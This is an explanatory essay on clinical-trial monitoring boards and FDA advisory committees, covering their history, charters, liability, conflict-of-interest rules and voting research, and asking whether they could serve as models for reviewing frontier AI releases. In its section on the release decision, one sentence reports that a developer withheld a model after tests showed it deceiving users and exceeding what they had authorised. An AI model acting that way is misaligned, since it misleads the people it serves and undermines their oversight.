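# Data Safety Monitoring Boards and FDA Advisory Committees as Models for AI Deployment Review

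## What the two medical bodies do, and the AI decision they might inform

A data safety monitoring board (DSMB) is a group of outside experts who review the results of a clinical trial while it is still running. They advise the trial's sponsor, the company or institution that initiates the trial and takes responsibility for it, on whether to continue, change or stop it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, convenes advisory committees of outside experts for advice on a product or a scientific question, usually in public. Neither the sponsor nor the FDA has to follow the advice it receives.

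Medicine came to use outside reviewers like these because the people who know a trial best often struggle to judge it impartially. A company that has spent years on a drug wants it to work, and so do the doctors who have enrolled their patients. AI developers are now in a similar position when they decide whether a powerful new model is ready for use, and some prominent people want governments to regulate AI the way they regulate drugs. How much of the medical model could apply to AI depends on details that popular accounts often get wrong, including who has the power to act.

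### One drug, from first trial to approval

Suppose a company has developed a tablet that it hopes will prevent second heart attacks. Before the company gives it to anyone, an institutional review board (IRB) has to approve the trial plan. An IRB is an ethics committee, often at the hospital or university where the trial will take place. Its members check whether the plan keeps the risks to participants as low as possible, and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the knowledge the trial should yield.

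People sometimes confuse the IRB with the monitoring board, since both protect participants. Unlike the monitoring board, the IRB must approve a trial before it can begin. The IRB continues to oversee the trial after it starts, but with less information than the board has. According to the FDA's draft guidance for sponsors, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the IRB generally sees only data that pool the treatment groups.

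In the first trial, 40 healthy volunteers take the tablet for two weeks. This trial probably has no monitoring board, because it could end before a board had anything to review, and the company's own safety staff can watch for harms that are recognizable from a single case. If a healthy volunteer suddenly loses most of his white blood cells, for example, the staff can suspect the tablet without a comparison group. A second trial, in a few hundred patients, helps the company choose a dose.

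In the third and largest trial, the company plans to enrol 8,000 heart attack survivors and randomly assign half to the tablet and half to a placebo, with neither patients nor doctors knowing who gets which. Monitoring boards are most common in trials of this type, according to *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, a review of the field. US regulations require a board only for certain emergency research that goes ahead without every patient's consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one for any trial whose participants risk death or serious illness.

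The company appoints a board, either on its own or jointly with the steering committee of doctors and others that helps it run the trial. The members are mostly heart specialists and people with experience running trials, and at least one is a biostatistician. None of them has any other role in the trial. They meet perhaps every six or twelve months, and sooner if something looks wrong.

After eighteen months, 90 of the trial's 4,000 patients have had strokes. Some heart patients have strokes whatever they take, so the company can learn very little from a single case and not much more from the total. The company, the doctors and the IRBs know only the total. The board has a table showing 60 strokes among the 2,000 patients on the tablet and 30 among the 2,000 on placebo. Results that show which treatment each patient received are called unblinded data, and the board is usually the only oversight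 group that sees such data on both safety and benefit.

On the strokes alone the tablet looks dangerous. The same table, though, lists 110 deaths from all causes on the tablet and 160 on placebo. A reviewer who saw only the strokes might well want to stop a drug that was keeping people alive. This is why the FDA wants boards to look at results on benefit even when their immediate worry is harm. (Whether differences of this size could be chance is a further question, and boards try to agree in advance on how they will answer it.)

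The board makes a recommendation to the sponsor, usually that the trial continue as designed, and its written report can then be a single sentence. It can also recommend that the sponsor stop the trial, suspend enrolment until a particular doubt is resolved, lower the dose, exclude a group of patients who seem to be at special risk, or tell participants about a newly discovered danger. Here the board recommends that the company stop enrolling people who have already had a stroke and warn the patients already in the trial. It sends the company its reasons and only the numbers the company needs to decide. The company agrees, and the trial continues.

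The board's work ends when the trial does. The company then learns which patients took the tablet, analyses the full results and applies to the FDA for approval. The agency's own scientists review the application, and many drugs get through this stage without an advisory committee. Committees take a lot of resources to convene, so the agency reserves them for cases with substantial uncertainty or disagreement about the data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*, which draws on interviews with 30 current and former committee members.

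The tablet is such a case, because the agency's reviewers disagree about whether the reduction in deaths justifies the extra strokes. The FDA assembles a committee of outside experts. The members see the finished results and both the company's and the agency's analyses, and they question both parties in a public meeting. They then discuss the FDA's questions and usually vote. Suppose eight members find that the benefits outweigh the risks and three disagree. The vote goes into the public record, and FDA officials then make the decision.

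### Where the power to act lies

In the case of the tablet, the monitoring board and the FDA panel only gave advice. The company changed the enrolment rules and could have refused to. The FDA will decide whether to approve the tablet, and the panel's eight-to-three vote does not determine that decision. News reports often credit these bodies with the decisions themselves, saying that a monitoring board "halted" a trial or that an FDA panel "approved" a drug.

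The FDA states that the sponsor makes the final decision on stopping a trial in response to a monitoring board's recommendation, though the FDA can also halt a trial on its own authority. Trial documents divide responsibility in the same way. The published protocol of one heart trial, *Assessment of Cutting-Balloon Angioplasty with Novel Bioabsorbable Polymer-Coated Everolimus-Eluting Stent*, provides for a three-member board whose members may call a meeting whenever they suspect a safety problem and may recommend stopping the study. An executive committee makes every final decision about changes to the study.

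Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, is the best-known example of the FDA deciding against an advisory committee's vote. Ten of the eleven committee members judged that the data did not show adequate efficacy, but the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market on provisional evidence. Members of the committee resigned. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the agency's leadership has the authority to approve a drug, however large the majority against it.

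A monitoring board's advice is harder to ignore than an advisory committee's. The sponsor of a trial has usually not seen the unblinded data, so if it rejects the board's advice, it does so knowing less than the board, and it has to answer for the consequences to patients. A safety recommendation can also legally oblige the sponsor to investigate whether it must report the underlying events to the FDA. FDA staff, by contrast, have usually spent months with an application before the advisory committee meets, so officials who reject the committee's vote can claim to know the evidence at least as well as its members. The main restraint on those officials is that anyone could watch the meeting.

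A monitoring board can normally convene itself, but an advisory committee meets when the FDA calls it and answers the questions the FDA asks. The FDA may therefore be able to avoid hearing an opinion it doesn't want by not asking for one.

### Where the two bodies came from

The monitoring board grew out of large, publicly funded heart trials. The FDA dates the first such committees to the early 1960s. *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, 2006) traces the idea back at least to the mid-1960s and counts the Coronary Drug Project among the first trials to use one. That trial began enrolling patients in 1965. It compared five drugs that alter blood fats with a placebo in 8,341 people who had had a heart attack, at 53 clinical sites. The National Heart Institute, the government body that funded it, had never been sure how best to organise such a large trial. It took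 advice from a Policy Board of senior scientists who had no part in the trial and whose duties under the protocol ranged from study design to removing investigators who performed badly.

In 1967 the institute commissioned a committee under Bernard Greenberg to report on how to run such studies. The Greenberg Report called a board of senior outside experts "almost essential" and asked for a mechanism to end a trial early, for instance when the accumulated data had already answered the question. It also said the institute should end a trial early "only with the advice and on the recommendation of consultants". This is a stronger role for outsiders than most monitoring boards have today. The institute kept the decision but was supposed to hear from outsiders before stopping a trial, whereas a modern sponsor can end one for business reasons without asking its board.

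Until 1968 the doctors running the Coronary Drug Project could see the results as they came in. In April of that year the Policy Board recommended that the doctors no longer see them and that a separate Safety Monitoring Committee review them instead. The new committee was not very independent by later standards. According to DeMets and colleagues, its first members were staff of the funding institute and of the trial's data centre, the chairman of the trial's steering committee, the head of its electrocardiogram laboratory and one outside statistician. More outsiders joined later. The committee reported its concerns to the Policy Board, which made recommendations to the institute, so both bodies were advisory from the start.

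Nearly all later cooperative trials at the institute followed this pattern, and other parts of the National Institutes of Health developed their own monitoring systems. Drug companies did not widely adopt the practice until the 1990s, when better statistical methods for examining unfinished trials were also becoming available.

FDA advisory committees are governed by the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress passed in 1972 to bring order to the many outside panels that federal agencies consulted and to let the public see what those panels were telling officials. The Act requires each committee to have a charter and a balanced membership, and to meet in the open unless a specific exception applies. It also limits committees to giving advice, except where another statute or the President provides otherwise. A monitoring board's advisory status comes instead from the sponsor's legal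 responsibility for its own trial and from the document under which the board agrees to serve.

### The release decision

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest current level of general capability. The release decision is the developer's decision to make such a model available, whether to its own staff, to selected customers or to the public. A developer that widens access in steps makes several release decisions for one model. Developers normally make these decisions themselves, based on their own safety tests. In late September 2026, for example, OpenAI chose to hold back a new model after tests showed it deceiving users and going beyond what they had authorised, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

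Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, thinks companies should not make this choice alone. On a podcast in October 2026, he argued that an AI company should first have to convince a regulator that its product is safe, as a drug company has to convince the FDA, and called this "the very least we should have for AI". In a later Guardian interview, quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he said companies should give an independent authority very good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm.

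The White House has taken the opposite view. Its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said in July 2026 that the administration would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Some members of Congress want to go further. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a November 2026 bill that would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before deployment.

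Hinton is asking for a counterpart to the FDA itself, with the power to refuse. A monitoring board or an advisory committee would be more modest. A developer could appoint the equivalent of a monitoring board for its next model without waiting for a new law, just as drug companies appoint boards that no regulation requires. Like a drug trial's sponsor, the developer would keep the final say. An advisory committee, by contrast, needs a public official with a decision to make. According to MeriTalk, the June 2026 executive order on advanced AI sets up voluntary testing and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. If a committee voted against a release, the government would have no power under that order to block it.

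## Writing a monitoring board's charter and protecting its members from lawsuits

A monitoring board gets most of its authority from its charter, which sets out its duties, its access to data and how it reports to the sponsor. Either the sponsor or the board can write the first draft, but both should agree to the charter before the board looks at any results. If the board changed its procedures after seeing the results, people might suspect that it had chosen them to fit those results. Members also need to know before they sign what happens if someone sues them, which many charters leave out.

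### A model charter, clause by clause

The DAMOCLES Study Group, a team of British trial researchers, published an influential charter template in *The Lancet* in 2005. Queen Mary University of London's *DAMOCLES Charter* (2022) is nearly identical to it.

The template starts with the board's duties. The board's overall aim is to protect patients and the trial's credibility, and its specific tasks can include checking the quality of the data, looking for evidence of benefit and harm, and finding out whether the people running the trial have followed its earlier recommendations. Under the template's suggested wording, the board should alert those people if the results would convince a broad range of doctors, including those who support the trial, that one treatment is clearly better or worse, and would probably change how they treat patients. The board should also alert them if the trial is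 clearly not going to produce an answer. This is a high standard, and mere unease about the extra strokes in the heart trial described earlier would not have met it.

The board should meet before the trial starts if possible, and no later than a year after the first patients enrol. At that meeting it can review a dummy report, which has all the tables but no numbers. Members can then ask for any missing tables before anyone knows what they will show. After that the board meets at least once a year, preferably in person, and members usually get the report two weeks in advance.

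The charter has to set a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision. The template's sample wording allows a meeting to go ahead at short notice with one clinician and one statistician, as long as one of them is the chair. If they are considering a major recommendation, the chair has to check with the absent members, and if any of them disagree, the whole board holds another meeting by phone. On a board of five, two members can therefore decide that a trial should continue, but they can't recommend ending it without consulting the other three. This makes continuing the default, which may not be safe if the treatment is doing harm.

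Members should try to reach a unanimous recommendation, and the template suggests that the chair speak last. If they can't agree they may vote, but they shouldn't routinely tell the sponsor how the vote went, because a three-to-two vote to continue would reveal that something in the results had worried or excited two members. *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (2005), the report of the group's research, found that boards usually decide by consensus. *Data monitoring committees* (Fleming, DeMets and colleagues, 2017) advises against voting altogether, because a good chair can usually bring members to agreement through discussion. The DAMOCLES version seems safer, because members who can't agree still need a way to decide what to recommend.

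The recommendation usually goes by letter to the sponsor or to the trial's steering committee, within about three weeks. The template sets no deadline for the reply. This is a serious gap. The heart trial enrolled 4,000 patients in eighteen months, or about 220 a month. If its board recommends that the company stop enrolling people who have already had a stroke, and the company takes two months to answer, about 440 more patients will join under the old rules. The template does ask the charter to specify what happens if the two parties disagree, for instance a joint meeting under an outside expert or a senior member of the trials office. (The trials office helps to run the trial, so an outsider would be the better choice.)

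After the trial, the board may meet the investigators to discuss the final data and may comment on their paper before publication. The charter should also specify when members can talk about their deliberations, for example twelve months after the main results appear. Under such confidentiality terms, members who believe that a sponsor is misleading the public about the results may have no permitted way to object. Fleming and colleagues raise this problem and mention mediation as a possible remedy.

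### What the FDA recommends and what US rules require

US regulations require a monitoring board only for emergency research on patients whose condition prevents them from consenting. An independent board is one of the conditions for an IRB to approve such a trial. Boards are also common where no rule requires them. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a finding that 29% of protocols approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003 included one.

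The FDA's current guidance on boards dates from 2006. Among other things, it recommends that a statistician who does not help run the trial analyse the interim results for the board (Ellenberg, 2012, *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*). In February 2024 the agency issued a draft replacement, which the law firm Morgan Lewis calls a substantial revision in *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024). The FDA does not appear to have made the draft final. *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, a page from Advarra, which sells services to trial sponsors, still described it in August 2026 as neither final nor in effect. Neither version is binding. In FDA guidance, "should" indicates a recommendation unless the text cites a specific law or regulation.

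The 2024 draft recommends that every board have a written charter, and that all members agree to it before the first look at the results. The FDA may ask to see it. At a minimum, the charter should cover:

- how the sponsor selects members and checks them for conflicts of interest
- how members join or leave, how the board can disband, and how the FDA will learn of the reasons
- the schedule of meetings, who may attend them, and the quorum, including which disciplines it must contain
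- which analyses the board will see, who prepares them, and how everyone keeps them confidential.

The removal provision gives members some protection, since a sponsor would have to explain to the regulator why it wanted to drop an inconvenient member. But the list doesn't cover how quickly the sponsor must reply, how to settle a dispute, what the board does after the trial, or who pays if a member is sued.

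Fleming and colleagues might object to a longer list, because they think charters have already become too long and legalistic. Some charters limit the number of meetings or confine the board to "just reviewing safety data". Fleming's group would prefer a charter of general principles, with the board taking a leading part in writing it, because nobody can foresee every problem that will arise in a trial. Their complaint is persuasive against rules that restrict the board, but much less so against a deadline for the sponsor's reply, which doesn't limit what the board can do.

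### What thirteen real charters contained

Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report in *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* that, until recently, nobody had published a study of what charters contain. Their main difficulty was obtaining charters. They requested them from 18 Covid-19 trials published in leading medical journals and received four. They then contacted nine more infectious-disease trials listed on a public registry and received one more charter. Three charters, all from commercial cancer trials, came from a legal database because lawsuits had forced the companies to hand them over. The last five were published as supplements to papers. Eight of the thirteen trials had public sponsors and five had commercial ones.

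The researchers compared the charters with the DAMOCLES template and counted which provisions they contained.

| Provision | Charters (of 13) |
|---|---|
| The board is advisory | 13 |
| The board sees data on both benefit and safety, at some or all meetings | 13 |
| The board has access to unblinded data as a matter of course | 10 |
| Members review the charter before joining or at their first meeting | 5 |
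| The sponsor or trial leaders must reply within a set time | 3 |
| There is a procedure for disputes between the board and the sponsor or trial leaders | 2 |
| The sponsor indemnifies members | 1 |

The three charters that did not give boards routine access to unblinded data set different rules. Under one, the board was expected to look at such data, but members could decline. Under another, the board had to ask a trial committee for it. The third, from a commercial breast cancer trial, limited the board to blinded data and included no way to request unblinded data. If a worrying pattern had emerged in that trial, the board might have been unable to tell whether the drug was causing it.

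Ten charters gave statistical thresholds for stopping the trial but no advice on how to apply them. A commercial charter instead allowed the board to recommend stopping whenever it was "not ethical to continue", and left members to work out what that meant.

Five charters preferred consensus with a vote as a fallback, and three relied on voting. Some had no procedure for reaching a decision, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. Its results section gives four, while its discussion section gives two that had no procedure for disagreements within the board.

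Both charters with a procedure for disputes came from British publicly funded trials. The charter of a malaria bed net trial provided for an outside arbitrator. The charter of a dengue trial allowed the board to stop monitoring and disband if the differences were "irreconcilable", and forbade members to announce either their recommendation or the sponsor's decision. The second procedure is hard to defend, because patients would lose their monitors just when those monitors were most worried, and nobody outside the trial would know.

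These numbers show that such gaps exist, but they are a poor guide to how common the gaps are. Eckstein and colleagues call their collection a convenience sample, meaning they took the charters they could get. Covid-19 and other infectious diseases are over-represented. Researchers willing to share a charter may well have better ones than those who aren't, while charters that surface in lawsuits could be worse than usual. Even in a random sample, finding indemnification in one charter out of thirteen would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 36%. Some provisions may also have been in other documents. Eckstein and colleagues mention the trial protocol and the statistical plan, and the obvious place for indemnification is the member's own contract. The study therefore can't establish that twelve of the thirteen boards lacked legal protection.

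### Who pays if a member is sued

Board members can be sued for letting a trial continue or for stopping it. Suppose the heart trial's board had seen an early table with 20 strokes on the tablet and 11 on placebo, and had decided to wait. The family of a patient who later had a stroke might have sued the members for failing to prevent it. If the board had ended the trial, investors in the company might have sued over the money they lost. Fleming and colleagues name both groups as possible claimants, along with company employees who have a financial stake in the result. Members may also have to testify under oath in legal proceedings.

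It is hard to tell how often this happens. *The child and adolescent psychiatry trials network (CAPTN)*, an account of a research network run from Duke University, describes lawsuits against board members as rare, and its authors knew of none that had succeeded. Ellenberg wrote that colleagues had advised on such cases, but that all of them had ended in confidential settlements. A settlement can cost a member money without counting as a success in court, so these accounts don't necessarily conflict. Fleming and colleagues, relying on personal communications, reported in 2017 that several members had been defendants or had given sworn testimony in the previous decade. None of the three accounts names a case, and the last two come from the same circle of experts, since Ellenberg co-wrote the 2017 paper. The risk to any one member is probably small, but a lawsuit can still take a lot of money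 and working time from an innocent member.

The usual protection is indemnification, a promise, typically from the sponsor, to cover a member's legal costs and any damages. In *Liability issues for data monitoring committee members*, DeMets, Fleming and colleagues (2004) warned that the indemnification language in company agreements sometimes protected only the company. In government trials, members typically had no signed agreement. They proposed sample wording for sponsors to include in both charters and consulting agreements.

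Fleming and colleagues describe several kinds of clause that members should refuse. Some contracts make members indemnify the sponsor. Others withdraw protection if a member has been negligent, without specifying who decides that. They recommend that the sponsor pay unless a court finds gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. Gross negligence is much worse than an ordinary mistake; a member who approved a trial's continuation without opening the report might be guilty of it. If the clause didn't require a court finding, a sponsor could stop paying simply by accusing the member. Because a member's lawyers will want their fees long before any court rules, the clause should also make the sponsor pay defence costs as they arise.

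Members should also be able to choose their own lawyers. In the heart trial, the company's best defence might be that it had never seen the unblinded results and had relied on the board, while the board's might be that it had warned the company, which had been slow to act. A company lawyer defending both would have to decide whom to blame. For this reason, Ellenberg thinks a promise from the sponsor is probably not the best solution, and would rather members bought their own insurance and included the cost in their fees. But insurers would need to know how large the risk is, and confidential settlements make that hard to find out.

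A sponsor's promise to indemnify members may affect a board's judgement. Fleming and colleagues drew on a meeting of experts from universities, companies and government, where some participants feared that full protection would encourage boards to take too many risks. Others replied that car insurance covers negligent drivers without apparently making them reckless. Most participants, and all of the paper's authors, favoured strong indemnification so that members could concentrate on the patients and the trial. Many of the authors sit on monitoring boards and would benefit from such protection, but their argument is still good, because a member who fears a lawsuit from a patient's family has a reason to stop a trial too soon. A promise that the sponsor can withdraw later is probably the greater threat to independence, since it gives members a reason to keep the sponsor happy.

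Publicly funded trials need other arrangements, because a federal law, the Antideficiency Act, prevents the National Institutes of Health from indemnifying people who don't work for the government. By 2012 several of its institutes were providing cover through contractors. A member's own university may also pay, but this can leave out the independent members a board most needs. When the psychiatry network set up its board, Duke's insurance generally covered members with Duke appointments but not outsiders. The network wanted most members to come from outside Duke so that the board would be independent, and found that the lack of cover made qualified people harder to recruit.

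### Whether sponsors should publish charters

Because charters are hard to obtain, outsiders often can't check whether a board had access to unblinded data or whether the sponsor had to respond to the board. DeMets, Zarin and colleagues called for more openness in *Bringing data monitoring committee charters into the sunlight* (2023), and Zarin and others argued again for access in *NEJM Evidence* in 2024. Eckstein and colleagues agree and suggest either requiring or rewarding publication.

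Resistance to sharing charters is easier to see in researchers' behavior than in published arguments. Eckstein and colleagues approached 27 trials and got five charters, though some of the others may have just ignored the email. Confidentiality is a weak reason to refuse, because a charter written before the trial begins can't reveal any results. Legal risk is a better reason, because lawyers for an injured patient could search a published charter for duties the board had neglected, and members without indemnification might reasonably object to that. But keeping the charter private gives them limited protection, since lawyers can demand it once a case has begun, which is how three of the thirteen charters became available.

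## Choosing members and handling their conflicts of interest

A drug company that sets up a monitoring board picks and pays the members and checks them for conflicts of interest, meaning financial or other stakes that could bias their judgement. Yet the board is supposed to be independent of the company. The FDA picks, pays and checks the members of its advisory committees, and federal law limits how it can handle their conflicts. Most research on conflicts concerns these committees because they leave a public record.

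### Who appoints and pays the members

The FDA's draft guidance recommends that a monitoring board include medical specialists and a biostatistician. It also recommends that some members have served on a board before and that some know the agency's rules for trials, and it describes both kinds of experience as critical for the chair. For trials with unusually high risks, it suggests including a medical ethicist.

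Members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for the board's work. For example, the company testing the heart tablet should not appoint a cardiologist who is paid to give talks for the company or for the maker of a rival tablet. This is only a recommendation, and the company judges for itself whether a candidate meets it.

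The FDA has about 30 advisory committees. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, describes how the FDA chooses their members. The FDA usually asks for nominations in the Federal Register, the government's journal of official notices. The health secretary, an assistant secretary and the FDA commissioner can also appoint members, so officials can still choose people they already had in mind.

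Standing members serve for up to four years, and the FDA can add temporary members for a single meeting. Most standing members become special government employees, who work temporarily for the government on no more than 130 days a year. The FDA generally pays them for their time and covers their travel and living expenses.

An advisory committee usually needs a wider range of expertise than a monitoring board, because it must judge how a product will work in ordinary use as well as what happened in a trial. The FDA's committee on pain drugs can include experts in anaesthesiology, opioid abuse, epidemiology and statistics. A separate committee covers drug safety and how to explain risks to the public. Each committee has 11 core voting members, while a monitoring board may have only three members. The pain committee met 17 times between June 2018 and May 2025, alone or with the safety committee,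 and the FDA invited an average of 29 people to each meeting.

### Consumer, patient and industry representatives

The FDA's drug advisory committees also have seats for representatives of consumers, patients and industry, but its draft guidance on monitoring boards recommends no such seats.

| Member | Basis for the seat | Votes? | Subject to conflict rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific expert | Expertise in the committee's field | Yes | Yes |
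| Consumer representative | Required by law | Yes | Yes |
| Patient representative | FDA practice since 1991 | Yes | Yes |
| Industry representative | Required by law on certain committees | No | No |

In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would limit employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official committee members. The policy applies only "where statutorily allowed", and it is unclear how far the law lets the FDA go. pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees* expected the policy to have little effect, because a 1997 law requires an industry member on each panel. Genevieve Kanter, who studies conflicts of interest at federal agencies, gave a narrower reading of the law in BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'*. She said officials had taken it to cover newly created committees, so the FDA might be able to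 remove industry members from committees that existed before 1997.

According to PharmTech, company employees can still present their views to committees even where the policy applies, and the agency allows rare exceptions. One expert quoted in Inside Health Policy's *In Vague Announcement, FDA Says It Will Cut Ad Comm Conflicts* (2025) called the policy "an announcement of nothing". Another researcher feared that it might signal a plan to bring in less qualified advisers who agreed with the administration. In March 2026, GAO still said that the two committees that review opioids could include a non-voting industry member. It is unclear how many industry members have lost their seats.

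Patient and consumer representatives are probably a greater concern than the industry representative, because they can vote and their ties to industry are harder to see. The industry representative can't vote, and everyone in the room knows whom that person represents. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. They searched online for advocacy groups in which the representatives were active, and then for the groups' donors. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies that year. At 11%, the donors included the sponsor of the drug under review.

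Representatives often didn't mention these ties at the meeting. The FDA's disclosure form may be part of the reason, because the section for such ties is titled "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't mention organisations. The true rates of these ties are probably higher, since the researchers counted a group as free of drug company money if they couldn't find its donors. But they did not test whether the money affected anyone's vote, and a group whose members badly need a treatment may favour approval with or without drug company money.

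### How the FDA deals with a financial conflict

Suppose the FDA invites a cardiologist to the meeting on the heart tablet, and she owns $40,000 of shares in a company that makes a competing drug. Before the meeting, she fills in a confidential form listing her financial interests related to the topic, including investments, consulting work, grants and contracts. She must also list those of her husband, any dependent children and any business partner. FDA staff rely on what she reports. Officials told GAO that they don't check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant.

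As a special government employee, she is subject to a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208. It generally bars federal employees from taking part in government matters that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. Her shares might lose value if the tablet reached the market, so she can't take part unless the FDA grants her a waiver.

The statute allows a waiver if the FDA finds that a member's interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. For special government employees on advisory committees, the FDA can instead find that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. This second test is looser, because a member with a large interest can pass if her expertise is rare enough. If a member meets neither test, the FDA recuses her from the meeting and may look for a replacement.

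A separate statute, 21 U.S.C. 379d-1, requires the FDA to disclose publicly, at least 15 days before the meeting, the type, nature and size of any interest it has waived, and its reasons. In January 2025, for example, a member of the pain committee owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA found that the committee needed the member's expertise and that the stock was not substantial, since it made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. The agency posted the waiver 18 days before the meeting and read out the details at the start.

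The public learns much less about members who have no financial conflict but might still look partial, such as one with a close friend at the company. The FDA can authorise them to take part if the government's interest in having them outweighs the doubts a reasonable person might have. It doesn't publish these authorisations, and its officials say federal ethics rules generally prevent it from doing so. According to Kanter and Mankowitz, the FDA issues them for 27% of meetings.

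The FDA used to publish a ten-step procedure for deciding whether a member had a financial conflict and, if so, whether they could still take part. It withdrew the procedure in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, although a 2012 law requires guidance on how the agency reviews members' financial interests. GAO recommended that the FDA set a timetable for new guidance and publish its current method in the meantime, and the health department agreed. Until the FDA publishes its method, outsiders can read the reasons for a waiver but can't check whether the agency treats similar cases alike.

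Waivers are now fairly rare. Between June 2018 and September 2024, the FDA invited members 2,566 times to drug committee meetings that were not about opioids. It recorded 123 recusals and granted 51 waivers, 24 of them for the cancer drugs committee. These figures exclude any experts the agency did not invite because it already knew about their ties.

### Whether financial ties change votes

In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined all 221 meetings of FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict. The FDA recused members in only about 1% of cases.

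The researchers examined one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about particular products to see whether conflicts of interest affected the votes. Leaving out everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but would not have changed which side won at any meeting.

The paper also compares individual members with colleagues at the same meeting. Members with any conflict were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). The paper describes this as a greater chance that the whole meeting would favour the drug, but the calculation uses individual votes.

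Oddly, the effect came from members with ties to a competitor, who were 20% more likely to vote for the drug. If money were driving votes, a member with shares in a rival company should have wanted the drug to fail. The study found no effect of ties to the drug's own maker, but only 11 meetings could be used for that comparison, far too few to rule one out. One of the paper's explanations is that people with ties to any drug company may be more sympathetic to the industry. In that case, excluding them would change the balance of opinion on committees even if no payment had ever changed a vote.

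*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger sample and did find an effect of ties to the drug's maker (the sponsor). Pham-Kanter, who is the same researcher as Genevieve Kanter, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. If members without ties had split evenly, about 60% of those tied only to the sponsor would have voted its way. For members who served on advisory boards solely for the sponsor, the odds ratio was 4.97, and on the same assumption about 83% would have voted its way.

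Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no significant bias, with an odds ratio of 1.16. Pham-Kanter concluded that exclusive ties are the problem. This is plausible, since someone who works for several companies depends less on any one of them. But the reported p-value of 0.48 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.77 to 1.75, so these members could be as biased as those tied only to the sponsor. A study of this kind also cannot show that payments caused the votes, because companies may prefer to hire advisers who already think well of their drugs.

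Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also studied FDA drug committees and found little significant evidence that members vote in their financial interests. Members' level of expertise and links to advocacy groups predicted votes better. Together, the three studies suggest that most financial ties have little or no effect on votes, but that advising only the sponsor may have a large effect.

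A small average effect can still change the result of a close vote. In 2005 an FDA committee considered whether three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors should stay on the market. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. Lurie and colleagues mention this meeting as background, but it was not in their sample, and it probably became well known because the result was so striking.

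### Payments that arrive after the vote

All these studies relied on ties that members had disclosed by the time of the meeting. In 2018 *Science* published an investigation by Charles Piller into payments that advisers received afterwards. His team analysed records from 2013 to 2016 in Open Payments, a federal website that lists drug companies' payments to doctors. According to Medical Xpress (2018), some advisers received significant payments from makers of drugs they had reviewed, or from competitors. MDedge's *Conflicts of interest among FDA advisers* reports that 40 of the 107 doctors in the sample received such payments.

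For example, no member of the panel that reviewed Brilinta, AstraZeneca's anti-clotting drug, had disclosed a conflict, but four of them later received money from drug companies, BioSpace reported. The FDA told Science that advisers must disclose a prospective employer but not payments they expect. The researchers named in the investigation denied having conflicts, according to JD Supra.

Many of the 40 might have been paid regardless of their votes, because companies hire prominent specialists whether or not they have advised the FDA. Comparing payments to advisers who voted for a drug with payments to those who voted against it would be more informative. Still, an adviser who hopes for consulting work later has a reason to please the company now, and the FDA's form has no question about such hopes. A ban on taking money from the sponsor for a year or two after the vote would address this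 more directly, though some experts would probably refuse to serve.

### Excluding conflicted experts or keeping them

Lurie and colleagues think advisers with large conflicts should not take part. They point out that courts dismiss jurors merely for reading newspaper coverage of a trial, although an advisory committee's decision can affect far more people. They also think conflicts are avoidable with enough effort, because no more than 20% of members had conflicts on seven of the 16 committees they studied.

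More recent evidence from vaccine committees supports them. Kanter, Lurie and Toni Mankowitz studied conflicts of interest on two federal panels from 2000 to 2024 in a JAMA paper published in August 2025. Two months earlier, the health secretary had cited such conflicts when he dismissed every member of one of the panels, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). That panel's reported conflict rate peaked at 43%. Since 2016 it had averaged 6.2% per meeting, compared with 1.9% on the FDA's vaccine committee, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Conflicts of Interest on CDC Vaccine Panel Were at Historic Lows*. The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, wrote that the FDA committee reported no conflicts in ten of the years since 2010.

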